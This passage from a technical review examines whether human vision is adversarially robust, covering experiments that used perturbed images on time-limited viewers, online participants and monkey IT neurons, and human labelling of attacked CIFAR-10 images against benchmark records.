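The group limited viewing time for two reasons. People with unlimited time to look at a cat almost always recognise it, which would make a small effect hard to detect. A short glance followed by static also leaves little time for later stages of the visual system to send signals back to earlier ones. The ten networks have no such feedback, so a person's answer after a glance is probably the closest human equivalent to a network's answer.

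If we treat a person who gets one glance as the classifier, the argument's second premise is false at a budget of 32 steps, because the patterns changed some answers. One-glance classification is a poor basis for the argument anyway, because people often misclassify unaltered photographs at a glance too.

We learn much less from the experiment about people who take their time. According to Elsayed and colleagues, the true class was still obvious in most of the pictures on a longer look. One exception, a cat, still looks like a dog after long viewing, although its white whiskers and the original outline of its head are visible. The group asks whether this picture is objectively a dog, or a cat that people mistake for one. The question is fair at this budget, because the separation that Yang's group measured in Restricted ImageNet guarantees that classes stay apart only for changes of up to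 about 23 brightness steps.

Feedback and deliberate thought may make people more robust when they have more time. Or the attack may have been limited by its ten networks, which have no feedback, and images designed on more brain-like networks might fool people however long they look. The results are consistent with both explanations.

The paper's first version was titled "Adversarial Examples that Fool both Human and Computer Vision", and the final version replaced "Human" with "Time-Limited Humans". MIT Technology Review's 2018 headline, *Human brains can be hacked like computers with adversarial examples*, greatly overstated the finding, which was that people made a few more mistakes when they saw the images only briefly.

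Veerabadran and colleagues later repeated the cat-and-dog test online with 50 people and no time limit. Participants misclassified 13.5% of the attacked images and 8.9% of the controls. That gap is about as large as the gap after a brief glance, so unlimited time does not seem to remove the effect when the perturbation is this large. They concede that the patterns may work partly by hiding the animal. An 8.9% error rate on the controls is surprisingly high for cats and dogs, which suggests that the patterns badly degraded some pictures or that some participants weren't paying attention.

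### Which picture looks more like a cat?

At smaller budgets, people with enough time name the object correctly almost every time, so counting their mistakes reveals little. Veerabadran and colleagues therefore showed people two altered versions of the same photograph, for example of an omelette, and asked which looked more like a cat. Both versions stayed on the screen until the person chose. Since the original photograph was the same, any consistent preference must come from the added patterns.

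The researchers designed these patterns on six networks, with budgets of 2, 4, 8 and 16 brightness steps. People at home sit at different distances and angles from their screens, so the attack had to keep working when the picture was rotated, shrunk or shifted. About 390 people took part in each of three experiments. Each participant also had eight trials with an obvious answer, such as an unaltered cat next to an unaltered dog, and the researchers discarded data from anyone who failed these checks.

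In one experiment, both versions came from a photograph that already showed the target class, such as a cat. One pattern made the photograph more cat-like to the networks, and the other made it less so. Asking people to compare the two is natural, but the attack might simply sharpen one picture and blur the other.

Another experiment used photographs of other things and compared a pattern aimed at "cat" with its mirror image. The two patterns have the same strength and texture, but one may be easier to notice, so people might just choose the picture that looks more distorted. In a separate test, people found the attacked version more distorted, but the researchers showed that this did not explain the choices.

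The third experiment compared a pattern aimed at "cat" with one aimed at "truck". For the same pair of pictures, the researchers sometimes asked which looked more like a cat and sometimes which looked more like a truck. People's choices depended on the question, so they cannot have been picking the sharper or more distorted picture each time. But neither question makes much sense for a picture of an omelette, and people may have interpreted the questions in different ways.

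In all three experiments, people chose the networks' favoured version more than half the time. Averaged over the four budgets, they chose it 53% to 55% of the time in the first experiment and 55% to 57% in the other two. The effect grew with the budget but was already measurable at 2 steps, compared with the 8 that attackers usually get on CIFAR-10. At 2 steps, people in the cat-and-truck experiment chose the favoured version on 52% of trials. The researchers found no sign that a few unusual pictures produced the effect, or that it depended on conspicuous patterns such as texture in an empty sky.

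They also compared two types of network. A convolutional network applies the same small filters across the image, a design inspired by the visual cortex. A self-attention network cuts the image into patches and can relate any patch to any other, a method from language processing. Patterns from both types swayed people, who chose the predicted version 51.5% of the time with the convolutional networks and 52.5% with the self-attention networks. The difference between the two types could be due to chance.

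The result was clearer when people saw two patterns aimed at the same class side by side, with a budget of 16 steps. They chose the one from the self-attention networks 60 to 63 percent of the time. These networks' patterns follow the edges of objects more closely, and people slightly preferred patterns with stronger edges. The layer that imitates the eye made no reliable difference. Veerabadran and colleagues conclude that people and networks are sensitive to some of the same subtle regularities in photographs, whether or not the network's design resembles the brain.

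### A bias is not a changed answer

The effect at a budget of 2 steps does not by itself contradict the second premise. A person fails under the same-answer rule only if the change makes them call the picture something else, and these people were not saying the omelette was a cat. When Veerabadran and colleagues asked participants to classify single attacked images, the participants made few errors even at 16 steps.

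Participants did not notice the influence on their choices. *Images altered to trick machine vision can influence humans too* (Elsayed and Mozer, 2024) reports that they typically felt they were choosing arbitrarily. A forced choice can reveal a signal this weak because people must answer even when they think they are guessing. *A New Kind of Adversarial Example* (2026) describes a newer test that included a "cannot tell" button to separate recognition from lucky guesses. If the earlier participants had been given such a button, many would probably have pressed it for the omelettes, leaving little bias to measure.

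But a weak bias can change an answer when someone is already undecided, as with an animal that looks equally like a husky and a wolf. So the second premise may fail for some ambiguous photographs even at small budgets. Nobody has measured how many such photographs there are, and these experiments used familiar, clearly different classes such as cats and trucks.

### Guessing the machine's label

Zhou and Firestone (2019), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, asked whether people can predict a network's mistakes. Many of their images were patterns with no real object in them that a network confidently labelled, such as a golden blob labelled "bagel". In the first of eight experiments, people saw the network's label next to a random one and guessed which the network had chosen. They were right 74% of the time. When the choice was among 48 labels, 88% of participants still matched the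 network more often than chance.

*What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers, 2020) showed that that last figure means little. In the test with 48 images and 48 labels, a person who matched the network on just two images counted as agreeing with it. By the same method, even blindfolded people would show about 45% agreement. On average, participants matched the network on 10% of the images, compared with 2% for guessing.

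The three researchers then ran their own tests with harder alternatives. For example, when a network had labelled an image with a bright orange curve "volcano", they offered "lighter", "missile" and "table lamp" as the other choices. People agreed with the network 28.5% of the time, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, compared with 49.8% when the alternatives were random. When the researchers generated patterns resembling television static, agreement was no better than chance.

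Both sets of results make sense if these images have some features of the class but too few to identify it. A person shown the labels "bagel" and "pinwheel" can work out that a golden blob looks more like a bagel. Zhou and Firestone draw a similar distinction when they note that a cloud can look like a dog without appearing to be one. Networks must choose a label whether an image only resembles an object or appears to be one.

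The dispute has little bearing on robustness, because most of the images were not photographs of anything and so had no correct answer for an attack to change. Zhou and Firestone doubt that people could see a gibbon in the altered panda, even in a forced choice. The later result at 2 brightness steps makes this less certain, though those patterns came from several networks and had to survive rotation and rescaling. Zhou and Firestone also suggest that human eyes may be too coarse to register such faint patterns. If so, that does not weaken the argument from human vision, which only requires people's answers to stay the same, whatever the reason.

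### Nobody has the gradient of a brain

An experiment on people tries only a few changes per photograph, and trying more could only reveal more failures, so the measured robustness is an upper bound. Attacks on networks also give an upper bound, but a white-box attack can search for the most harmful change, while people have only been tested with transfer attacks.

Networks can also look very robust when the attacker lacks access to them. Sitawarin, Chang and colleagues (2023), in *PubDef*, trained networks to resist transfer attacks from a few public networks, then tested them on images designed on 24 public networks with 11 attack methods. Under the most damaging combination of network and method, accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 88.6%, compared with 68.8% for the best network of the same design given ordinary adversarial training.

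Those figures don't measure how well the first network would do against an attacker who has its gradient, which its training did not prepare it for. Someone who could test both networks only with transfer attacks, as is the case for researchers who study people, would still rank the first network as more robust.

*Biologically Inspired Mechanisms for Adversarial Robustness* (2020) describes networks that are a closer parallel to people because they imitate how the eye fixates on parts of a scene. Researchers can compute these networks' gradients, which they can't do for a person, so they can run white-box attacks on them. Those attacks consistently did more damage than attacks designed on an ordinary network.

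An attacker without the gradient can try to estimate it by testing how the target responds to many slightly different images. This is hardly practical with people. A colour image of 256 × 256 pixels, the size used in most of the experiments by Veerabadran's group, has 196,608 values that an attacker could change. Distinguishing a choice rate of 52% from one of 50% with reasonable confidence takes about 2,500 answers, and no participant in the experiment by Elsayed and colleagues completed more than 950 trials.

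Another option is to fit a network to recordings of brain activity and use its gradient instead. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* (2025) does this with scans of people looking at photographs. But a model can predict responses to ordinary photographs well and still have a different gradient from the brain. The paper acknowledges that nobody knows how targeted noise affects actual brain responses.

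Attackers' lack of access to the human visual system does not explain why people do so much better than ordinary networks, because ordinary networks also fail under transfer attacks. Elsayed and colleagues tested their images on two networks they had not used to design the attack. It succeeded on 57% to 89% of the images, depending on the network and the pair of classes, even though one of the networks had been adversarially trained. The same attack raised people's error rate by only 4 to 9 percentage points, even when they saw the images only briefly.

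The contrast is just as large at a budget of 2 steps. In the cat-and-truck experiment, a network that was not used to design the patterns chose the predicted version 85.3% of the time, compared with 52% for people. If the pattern decided some choices and a coin toss decided the rest, the pattern would decide about 71% of the network's choices and 4% of people's. Inattentive participants account for some of this difference, but Veerabadran and colleagues consider that a minor factor.

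The strongest transfer attack that Sitawarin and colleagues tried reduced the accuracy of undefended networks from 96.3% to 0.0% on CIFAR-10 and from 80.4% to 0.0% on ImageNet. No white-box attack on people could push their accuracy below 0%, so people are at least as robust as these networks. This does not settle whether they are robust enough for the argument.

Transfer attacks also work best on systems similar to the ones they were designed on. The two extra networks in the experiment by Elsayed's group shared their basic designs with three of the ten that the group attacked, and all twelve were trained on ImageNet. People differ from those ten networks much more than the two extra networks did. An attack that exploits a quirk of ImageNet networks will barely affect someone without that quirk, even if other changes of the same size would fool them easily. The comparison shows that people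 largely lack the weakness these networks share, but they may have other weaknesses that no ordinary network would help an attacker find.

Stronger transfer attacks may come closer to finding them. Elsayed and colleagues noticed that an altered picture of a cat looks more dog-like to people when the attack has to fool more networks at once. They caution that the image may be turning into a real picture of a dog, in which case "dog" would be a correct answer. The same uncertainty applies to attacks designed on robustly trained networks, which change people's answers far more often than the attacks described here.

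## Attacks designed on robustly trained networks, tested on monkeys and people

An attack on an ordinary network mostly exploits faint patterns that people hardly use. Adversarial training stops a network from relying on many of these patterns, so an attacker has to change something more substantial to fool it, perhaps something that people rely on too. Several teams at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, each including the neuroscientist James DiCarlo, tested this by using robustly trained networks to design attacks on monkeys' brains and on people's answers.

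### Small changes and a monkey's neurons

The inferior temporal cortex (IT) is the last stage of the brain pathway that monkeys and people use to recognise objects. Guo, Lee and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarially trained neural representations may already be as robust as corresponding biological*, loosely compare it to the network layer just before the one that picks a class. They wanted to know how much a small change to a photograph can alter the activity of IT neurons.

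They recorded from 21 sites in the IT of a monkey that kept its eyes on a fixed point. At each site, an electrode picked up the firing of several neighbouring neurons. Since nobody can compute a neuron's gradient, the team fitted a network to imitate the 21 sites and attacked that network instead. They started from a ResNet50, a standard image network with 50 layers, which they chose in a version adversarially trained at an ℓ2 budget of 2. For six days they repeated the same cycle:

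1. For each site, they used the network's gradient to design one change to a photograph that should raise the site's activity and another that should lower it. They kept the one with the larger predicted effect.
2. They showed the monkey the original and changed photographs in shuffled order, each for 100 milliseconds, and counted how often each site fired shortly afterwards.
3. They retrained the network on these responses and started again the next day with new photographs.

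On the first day, the network's 21 outputs had no real connection to the sites, so the attacks were little better than guesses. By the sixth day, changes with an ℓ2 size of 1 shifted the sites' responses 2.7 times as far as they had on the second day. They also shifted the responses much further than random noise of the same size or a faint blend with another photograph did.

Neurons fire a certain number of times per second, while a network's units output numbers on an arbitrary scale. To compare them, Guo and colleagues divide each response by its normal range. Let r(x) be the response of a site or unit to a photograph x, and σ the standard deviation of its responses across many unaltered photographs. The normalised sensitivity at a budget ε is

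s(ε) = average over x of [ max |r(x) − r(x + δ)| ] / σ, where ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε

A value of 1 means the worst small change moves the response about as far as switching from an average photograph to another one typically does.

Units in an ordinary ResNet50 had a sensitivity of more than 10. The monkey's sites were about ten times less sensitive, which fits the common view that primate vision is more robust than ordinary networks. But units in two robustly trained networks, trained at a budget of 3, were slightly less sensitive than the monkey's sites.

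The real gap may be larger, because the monkey's figure is a lower bound on how fragile its neurons are. For each network unit, the researchers ran 100 white-box attacks and took the worst result, but for the monkey they could only attack an imperfect imitation. They also counted a change in firing as negative if it went in the opposite direction from the prediction, so that random variation would not inflate the average.

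The changes were very small. The sites responded to changes with an ℓ2 size of 1, while turning a single pixel from black to white has a size of 1.73. All 21 sites became more sensitive as the limit on the size of the change rose from 1 to 10.

Guo's team also tested whether changing an image could override a site's preference for one category. One site fired strongly for pressure gauges and weakly for dogs. A change of size 2.5 was enough to make it fire as strongly for photographs of dogs as for pressure gauges, and the average size required across 17 sites was about 4. At size 10, the changed photographs drove the sites to 310 spikes per second on average, compared with 216 for their preferred category. The changed photographs mostly did not look like members of the preferred category.

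### Fragile neurons do not imply fragile perception

Guo and colleagues call it an apparent paradox that primate vision seems robust when the neurons it depends on are not. They suggest that recognition may be less robust than people think, or that the brain may correct the errors, either across the whole population of IT neurons or in a later area.

Lonnqvist, Machiraju and Herzog (2022), in *A comment on Guo et al. (2022)*, reply that a paradox arises only if a few IT neurons carry the object's category by themselves. If the monkey still saw a dog, as they assume, the category must depend on many neurons together. They add that in a system with many layers, robust parts are neither necessary nor sufficient for a robust whole.

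Suppose, for example, that a later brain area decides whether a picture shows a dog by averaging the responses of 1,000 IT sites. A change to the picture that moves one site by three standard deviations and leaves the rest unchanged moves the average by only 0.003 standard deviations. To alter the decision, an attacker would have to push many sites in the same direction at once. That is a different task from the one Guo's team set their network, and it may take a larger change to the picture.

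The monkey only had to look at a dot, so nobody knows what it saw. Guo's team also tested 50 people recruited online, who saw two pictures in quick succession and said whether they were identical. When one picture contained a change of size 1 designed for the monkey's neurons, people were right 51% of the time, and guessing would give 50%. They were right 97.4% of the time on obviously different pairs, so inattention does not explain the result. If the changes had made a dog look like a fish to people, they could have told the pictures apart. So if human IT is about as sensitive as the monkey's, small changes can greatly change neurons' responses without altering what a person sees. The test does not cover changes designed to alter a person's answer.

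A later experiment changed the activity of groups of recording sites together. Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues (2025), in *Noninvasive precision modulation of high-level neural population activity via natural vision perturbations*, recorded from three monkeys, usually at about ten sites per experiment. They showed a monkey more than 10,000 photographs, fitted a robustly trained ResNet50 to the responses overnight, and used it to design changes to new photographs for the next day. Each change was meant to shift the sites' activity in a chosen way, such as raising it at site 3 and leaving it unchanged at all the others.

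In an experiment with seven sites, the researchers raised the activity of three, one at a time, by an average of 3.5 to 5.4 standard deviations, while the other sites mostly stayed close to normal. When they targeted combinations of sites, the targeted activity typically shifted by 2.7 standard deviations, about 2.6 times as much as the unwanted side effects on a single picture. The method worked almost as well when the pictures appeared in a sequence resembling someone's glances around a room. The network predicted larger effects than the monkeys showed.

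Gaziv, Goulding and colleagues describe the changed pictures as nearly indistinguishable from the originals, and suggest that many different states of IT may correspond to the same percept. That would support Lonnqvist's side of the dispute. However, the experiment shows that an attacker can shift activity at several sites in a coordinated way, which an attack on the category would require. Ten sites are a tiny sample of the roughly 10 million neurons in IT, and the team did not test perception. The search also limited the side effects on other sites instead of the size of the change to the pixels, so its results do not correspond to any particular perturbation budget.

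### Why a robustly trained network is a better guide

All these attacks depend on a network whose gradient resembles the brain's. Prince, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric control along the encoding axes of IT neurons uncovers hidden differences*, tested how much adversarial training helps. They fitted an ordinary ResNet50 and a robustly trained one to recordings from face-selective parts of IT in two monkeys. Both networks predicted responses to new photographs about equally well.

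The researchers used each network to edit ten photographs in 11 steps, ranging from versions meant to suppress a site's firing to versions meant to boost it. With the robustly trained network, the firing followed the intended steps closely, with an average correlation of 0.86 over five sites in the first monkey and 0.71 in the second. With the ordinary network, the correlations were 0.47 and 0.31. The researchers also made pictures for which one network predicted strong firing and the other predicted weak firing, and only the robustly trained network's predictions correlated positively with the responses. The robust network's edits seemed to emphasise the outlines of faces, while the ordinary network's edits emphasised textures such as hair and fur.

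Oddly, two networks can predict a neuron equally well but differ greatly in how well they can be used to steer it. Wang, Prince and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *A Regression Theory of Dissociation between Brain Prediction and Control*. In a simplified case, a neuron responds only to a feature A, such as a large outline. A model of the neuron gives A a weight of 1 but also gives a weight of 3 to B, a fine detail that the neuron ignores. In natural photographs, B varies only a hundredth as much as A, so the model's output still correlates with the neuron's at above 0.999.

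An attacker who follows the model's gradient changes the picture three times as much along B as along A. If the total change has size 1, A changes by only 0.32, so the neuron's response changes by less than a third of what was possible and a tenth of what the model predicted. Most of the change goes into B, a fine detail that the neuron does not use. Such details vary little in photographs, so fitting a model to photographs does little to correct the weights it gives them.

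The theory concerns models of single neurons, but it would also explain why attacks designed on ordinary networks affect people so little. It fits Prach and Lampert's finding that an ordinary network can classify most CIFAR-10 photographs from their weakest components alone. Adversarial training makes such components useless to a network, so an attack on the trained network uses less of its allowed perturbation on them.

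Other work suggests that the advantage of robustly trained networks is not limited to ResNets. *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* reports that, among networks fitted to brain scans, changes designed on one ordinary network mostly failed to carry over to networks of other designs, while changes designed on robustly trained networks did carry over and altered the pictures in meaningful ways. An abstract in *SfN 2025 Nanosymposium* (2025) reports that a robustly trained self-attention network also steered real neurons as intended.

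In *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026) cite a 2026 paper by Prince's group as further evidence that robustly trained networks give stronger control over neurons. But they warn that an attack can transfer when the similarity is only partial, so its success does not show that a network has the same category boundaries as people. Partial similarity is enough for the argument from human vision, because a network that finds changes people respond to is useful even if it disagrees with people about many other pictures.

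### Nine animals in 200 milliseconds

In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) used robustly trained networks to design attacks meant to change people's answers. They merged ImageNet classes into nine familiar categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. Each picture was 224 × 224 pixels and appeared for 200 milliseconds, with no static before or after it. The viewer then chose one of nine buttons, with no time limit. The team recruited 119 people online.

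The researchers designed the image changes on four versions of ResNet50, one ordinary and three adversarially trained at ℓ2 budgets of 1, 3 and 10. A disruption attack was meant to move the network's answer from the correct category to any other, and a targeted attack to move it to one particular category, such as from "dog" to "crab". They used no data from people to design either kind, so these were transfer attacks.

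People sometimes press a button at random because their attention has wandered. To correct for this, the team mixed in trials with a blue circle or triangle that nobody should get wrong. If a person answers at random on a share γ of trials, and chooses some category at a measured rate m, the corrected rate is

p = (m − γ/9) / (1 − γ)

The correction was usually small, since the average γ was 4.9% and at least half of the participants had a γ of zero.

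The team expected people to be stable up to an ℓ2 budget of 30, because random noise of that size barely affects them. According to the supplement to *Strong and Precise Modulation of Human Percepts via Robustified ANNs*, people misclassified 11.6% of unaltered pictures and 13.4% of pictures with this noise added. Changes designed on the ordinary network also had almost no effect on people.

When changes designed on the network trained at a budget of 3 were applied at a budget of 30, about 90% of people's answers no longer matched the original category. People's robust accuracy at a budget of 30 is therefore at most about 10% under the original-label rule. A program that answered "dog" to every picture would score about 11% if the nine categories were equally common.

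The targeted attacks did more than ruin the picture. At the same budget, people chose the attacker's target about 60% of the time, compared with 11% for random button presses. Ruining the picture might be enough to cause errors, since people had no button for "cannot tell" and had to choose some animal. Blending in a real picture of the target category had no effect on how often people chose the target. Two ImageNet photographs are typically about 130 apart, so a budget of 30 allows a mixture with a little under a quarter of the second photograph.

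Targeted attacks also worked on images from outside ImageNet, succeeding 55% of the time on pictures the team collected from the internet and social media, and 70% of the time on random static. They worked less well, but still worked, for categories the team had not used before, such as koala, owl and zebra. The result with static recalls Dai and Gifford's point that a small change can give meaning to an image that had none, although some of these pictures did not look convincingly like animals.

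More time to look did not help people much. At a budget of 20, the attacks disrupted about the same share of answers after 800 milliseconds of viewing as after 200. People in Elsayed's experiment saw the images only briefly, so it was unclear whether a longer look would restore the right answer. For these attacks it does not seem to, although 800 milliseconds is still far from unlimited viewing.

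The amount of adversarial training also mattered. Changes designed on the network trained at a budget of 1 were much less effective, and those designed on the network trained at 10 required somewhat larger budgets than those designed on the network trained at 3. A network with too little adversarial training presumably still produces changes that consist largely of details people ignore. It is less clear why training at a budget above 3 should make the changes less effective.

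To compare people with networks fairly, the team showed the same pictures to a second network with the same design and training but different random starting weights. The changes had to be about twice as large to disrupt people as often as they disrupted this second network. But the second network was much more like the attacked network than a person is, which probably makes people look more robust than they are.

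### At which budgets do people fail?

Robustness benchmarks for ImageNet allow much smaller changes than an ℓ2 budget of 30. Reznik and colleagues describe a widely used public ranking that allows an ℓ∞ change of 4/255, and Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo treat an ℓ2 budget of 3 as the common choice for adversarial training. The table puts these budgets on the same scale as the human results.

| ℓ2 size | Brightness steps per value, if spread evenly | What this size corresponds to |
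|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.7 | People could not detect changes designed for a monkey's neurons |
| 3 | 2 | Common budget for adversarial training on ImageNet |
| 6.1 | 4 | Largest ℓ2 change possible within an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 |
| 9 | 6 | People chose the attacker's target about 10% of the time |
| 20 | 13 | Disruption was about as strong after 800 milliseconds as after 200 |
| 30 | 20 | About 90% of answers left the original category, and about 60% matched the target |
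| 130 | 85 | Typical distance between two ImageNet photographs |

At budgets of 20 and 30, the second premise of the argument from human vision is false under the original-label rule. The premise was already doubtful at these sizes before Gaziv's 2023 experiment. Tramèr's team had replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a change of only 19, and Guo and colleagues cite that work as a warning that ℓ2 budgets above 19 no longer measure whether two pictures show the same thing. Gaziv's experiment showed that an automatic search can find such changes for nearly any photograph, without a person deciding what to paint.

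The result near 9 is more informative. People misclassified about 12% of unaltered photographs. If those errors were spread evenly over the eight wrong categories, each would get about 1.5% of the answers, which is a better baseline than chance because people can see the picture. The attack's 10% success rate at a budget of 9 is several times that baseline. A disruption attack can target whichever of the eight categories is easiest to reach, so it probably changes more answers at the same budget. The premise therefore starts to fail for a noticeable share of photographs at an average change of about six brightness steps per value, if not earlier.

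At a budget of 3, the experiment does not refute the premise that humans see robustly. Targeted attacks of that size had not reached the 10% mark. If people need changes twice as large as the second network does at small budgets too, a change of 3 affects them about as much as a change of 1.5 affects that network, which was trained to resist changes of 3. Pilot data in *Targeted perturbations reveal brain-like local coding axes in robustified, but not standard* also suggest that people cannot detect changes of size 5, though the pilot tested whether people noticed noise, not how they named objects. The faintest patterns that Veerabadran's group used, with an ℓ2 size of at most 3.5, slightly biased people's forced choices, but there was no sign that people would have named the object differently.

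The ℓ∞ budget of 4/255 is a harder case. It allows an ℓ2 change of up to 6.1, which the factor of two converts to a change of about 3 for the network. The four robustly trained networks that Reznik and colleagues list were all trained at this budget, and they still lose between 17 and 29 percentage points of accuracy under it, though on the much harder task of choosing among 1,000 classes. People might therefore lose some accuracy at this budget, but probably not much on nine familiar animals. Networks trained against ℓ∞ changes were also significantly worse at steering people's answers than those trained against ℓ2 changes, which suggests that the ℓ∞ budget is less dangerous to people than its ℓ2 size implies.

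But these figures depend on the network that designed the attack. At a budget of 30, switching from an ordinary ResNet50 to a robustly trained one reduced people's measured robust accuracy from nearly the level for unaltered pictures to about 10%. Someone who had tested people only with ordinary networks would have concluded that they resist changes of that size. A better network for designing attacks could reduce measured accuracy further, and might do so even at budgets where people now appear robust. One way to build such a network is to refit it to people's answers each day, as Guo's team did with the monkey's neurons. The team proposed a similar experiment on people in 2022, but the 2023 attacks were designed in a single round without human data.

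Because people fail at 30, they can't serve as an example of robustness there, but some classifier might still be robust. A nearest-neighbour classifier would withstand any change of 30 to its stored photographs, provided that those of different classes are more than 60 apart, as most pairs probably are. Under the original-label rule, it would easily outscore people, even though it would still label pictures "dog" when nine out of ten people see some other animal in them.

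## How people do on the CIFAR-10 robustness benchmark

The standard test for robust networks uses smaller images than the experiment with nine animals, and usually allows smaller changes to them. It lets an attacker change each pixel value in CIFAR-10's 10,000 test images by up to 8/255, or eight brightness steps. Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) trained a network that set the record on this test, then tried to label the attacked images that fooled it themselves. They estimate in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* that people would score about 90% on the test.

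### The benchmark and its record

The test uses a program called AutoAttack, which runs four attacks and counts an image as an error if any of them makes the network answer wrongly. Two of the attacks are versions of projected gradient descent. They move every value a small step in the direction that raises the network's error, pull back any value that has gone past the budget, and repeat. A third looks for the smallest change that produces a different answer. The fourth, Square Attack, tries random changes and keeps the ones that help, without using the gradient. *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy* (Redgrave and Czajka, 2025) explains that this mixture matters because some defences only make the gradient useless to an attacker, and an attack that doesn't need it can expose them.

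RobustBench, a public ranking of robust classifiers, lists an ordinary network that labels 94.78% of unaltered images correctly and 0.0% under attack. An adversarially trained network from 2018 scores 44.04% under attack. A 2024 network set the record at 73.71%, with 93.68% on unaltered images, and still held first place in April 2026. A modified version scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, but an attack tailored to the modification lowers that to 73.10%, so the ranking puts it second.

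### A predicted ceiling near 90%

To see how much further training could go, Bartoldson's team trained networks with between 6 million and 316 million weights on up to 100 million computer-generated images of varying quality. They then fitted a formula to the results. For images that match real CIFAR-10 photographs perfectly, it is

L = 6.69 / N^0.24 + 9.89 / D^0.23 + 0.48

Here L is a measure of the network's error on clean and attacked images, N is the number of weights and D the number of training images. Doubling N or D shrinks its own term by about 15%, but the 0.48 stays however large the network and the dataset become. A second fit converts error into accuracy under attack:

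accuracy = 1.2575 − 0.7496 · L

With L = 0.48, this gives a predicted ceiling of 89.8%. The ceiling is lower for images from existing generators. With one of the best generators the team used, the remaining error is 0.56 and the ceiling is about 84%. A more complicated formula, fitted to all the image qualities at once, gives a remaining error of 0.52 even for perfect images, which puts the ceiling at 87%. These accuracies are for a simpler attack than AutoAttack, and networks typically score about one point higher against it.

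Attacking every image during training makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as usual. Training takes roughly 7,822 · N · D operations in total, where N is the number of weights in the network and D is the number of training images. The record network took a little over 10²¹ operations. Bartoldson and colleagues estimate that reaching human performance would take about 10³⁰, or some 3,000 years on 25,000 of the fastest chips of the time. According to the formula, the best network that 10³⁰ operations could train would have about 3 trillion weights, use 45 trillion training images, and score about 89%.

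That is an extrapolation by a factor of several hundred million, so neither the estimate of the computing needed nor the ceiling deserves much confidence. All the networks were also WideResNets trained by one method. The paper's abstract says that perfect robustness is impossible, but a curve fitted to one kind of training can't establish that for every classifier. The paper's more modest conclusion, that researchers need better algorithms and designs and not just more computing, seems right.

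### Where the 90.46% comes from

The record network failed on 2,629 of the 10,000 images. Three members of the research team labelled the attacked versions of these images in batches of 100, at their own pace over several days. For each image, they picked one of the ten classes and marked their confidence as low or higher. They also labelled the unaltered versions. GPT-4, an OpenAI language model that accepts images, also labelled the attacked versions.

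On average, the three people got about 1,675 of the 2,629 right. They did not look at the other 7,371 attacked images, which the network had labelled correctly. Bartoldson's team simply assumed that people would get all of those right too:

(7,371 + 1,675) / 10,000 = 90.46%

This figure is an upper bound, partly because people would surely make a few mistakes among the 7,371. The attacker was also trying to fool the network, so the judges faced only a transfer attack. So did GPT-4, which got 1,160 of the 2,629 images right, while the network got none. The same calculation would give GPT-4 85.31%. Bartoldson and colleagues warn that this does not make GPT-4 more robust than their network, since nobody had attacked GPT-4. They give the same warning about the human figure.

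Using people as an existence proof requires a lower bound on their robust accuracy. An upper bound of 90.46% would still allow an accuracy of 70%, which would not even show that the network's score can be beaten.

However, the judges would have made some of their errors without the attack. Their accuracy was 25% lower on the attacked images than on the unaltered versions. If that means percentage points, they got about 89% of the unaltered versions right and would have made some 300 of their 954 errors anyway. The attack would then have lowered their overall accuracy by between six and seven percentage points. The judges may have made errors on the unaltered versions because CIFAR-10 images are tiny, and those that fool a good network probably include many of the hardest.

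Three colleagues from one laboratory are a very small sample, and they knew the pictures were altered. But they knew CIFAR-10 well and could look for as long as they liked, so short viewing times and unfamiliar classes can't explain the result. For a noticeable share of photographs, at least one change within the standard benchmark's limit alters people's answers.

### Images that no longer show their class

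Some of the attacked images no longer looked like their labeled class, and Bartoldson and colleagues call these images invalid. To screen out lucky guesses, they counted an image as valid only if at least two of the four judges got it right, or if one person got it right with higher confidence. By this rule, 1,902 images were valid and 727 were invalid.

Most of the invalid images showed nothing clear. But for 39% of them, about 280 images, most people gave the same wrong answer as the network. These pictures clearly show another class. For example, a cat has turned into a bird and a horse into a dog. Eight steps can therefore turn a horse into what people see as a dog, even though no horse and dog in the collection could be turned into the same picture with fewer than 27 steps each. Class separation measures the distance to the dogs in the collection, which can be much greater than the distance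 to the nearest picture that looks like a dog.

Tramèr and colleagues had expected something like this. In 2020 they edited handwritten digits from MNIST because it was the only dataset on which networks strongly resisted small changes. They argued that harder datasets would show the same conflict once networks became robust enough on them.

Bartoldson's team recalculated the scores without the 727 invalid images. The network gets 7,371 out of 9,273 right, or 79.49%, and people get 96.46%. Both scores go up by about six points, so people stay about 17 points ahead. The human score was bound to rise because the team used the same judges' mistakes to choose which images to drop. A fairer test would have one group of people pick out the invalid images and measure another group on the rest. The rule also ignores whether the judges had recognised the unaltered photograph, so a few of the 727 may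 have been unrecognisable even before they were altered.

The team notes that the 90.46% for people is close to the 89.8% ceiling for networks, and suggests that both fall short of 100% because attacks make about a tenth of the images invalid, and nobody can get those right. This is possible, but the human score comes from images designed to fool the record holder, and the ceiling is for a hypothetical network that is far better. Attacks on more robust networks tend to affect people more, so images designed to fool the hypothetical network might well push the human score below 90%.

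Training can also produce invalid images. In one example, the weaker attack used during training changed a horse into something that could be a horse or a dog, but the network was still trained to answer "horse". Adversarial training at this budget therefore trains networks, to some extent, to classify images differently from people.

### Who decides the right answer

Under the true-label rule, the right answer for the horse that now looks like a dog is "dog", because that is what people see. People as a group therefore cannot be wrong. A single person can still disagree with the majority, but it would be odd to call that a lack of robustness.

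The rule also helps the network, which answered "dog" as people did and would be marked correct on the 280 or so images of this kind. But this does not establish a robust accuracy of 76.5% under the true-label rule, because AutoAttack searches only for changes that move the network away from the original label. It does not search for images that people now call a dog while the network still answers "horse", and there could be many of those.

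The benchmark uses the original-label rule, under which the right answer is still "horse" and the three judges were wrong. This rule makes sense if the goal is to know what stood in front of the camera, and the altered pixels may still contain enough information to identify the horse.

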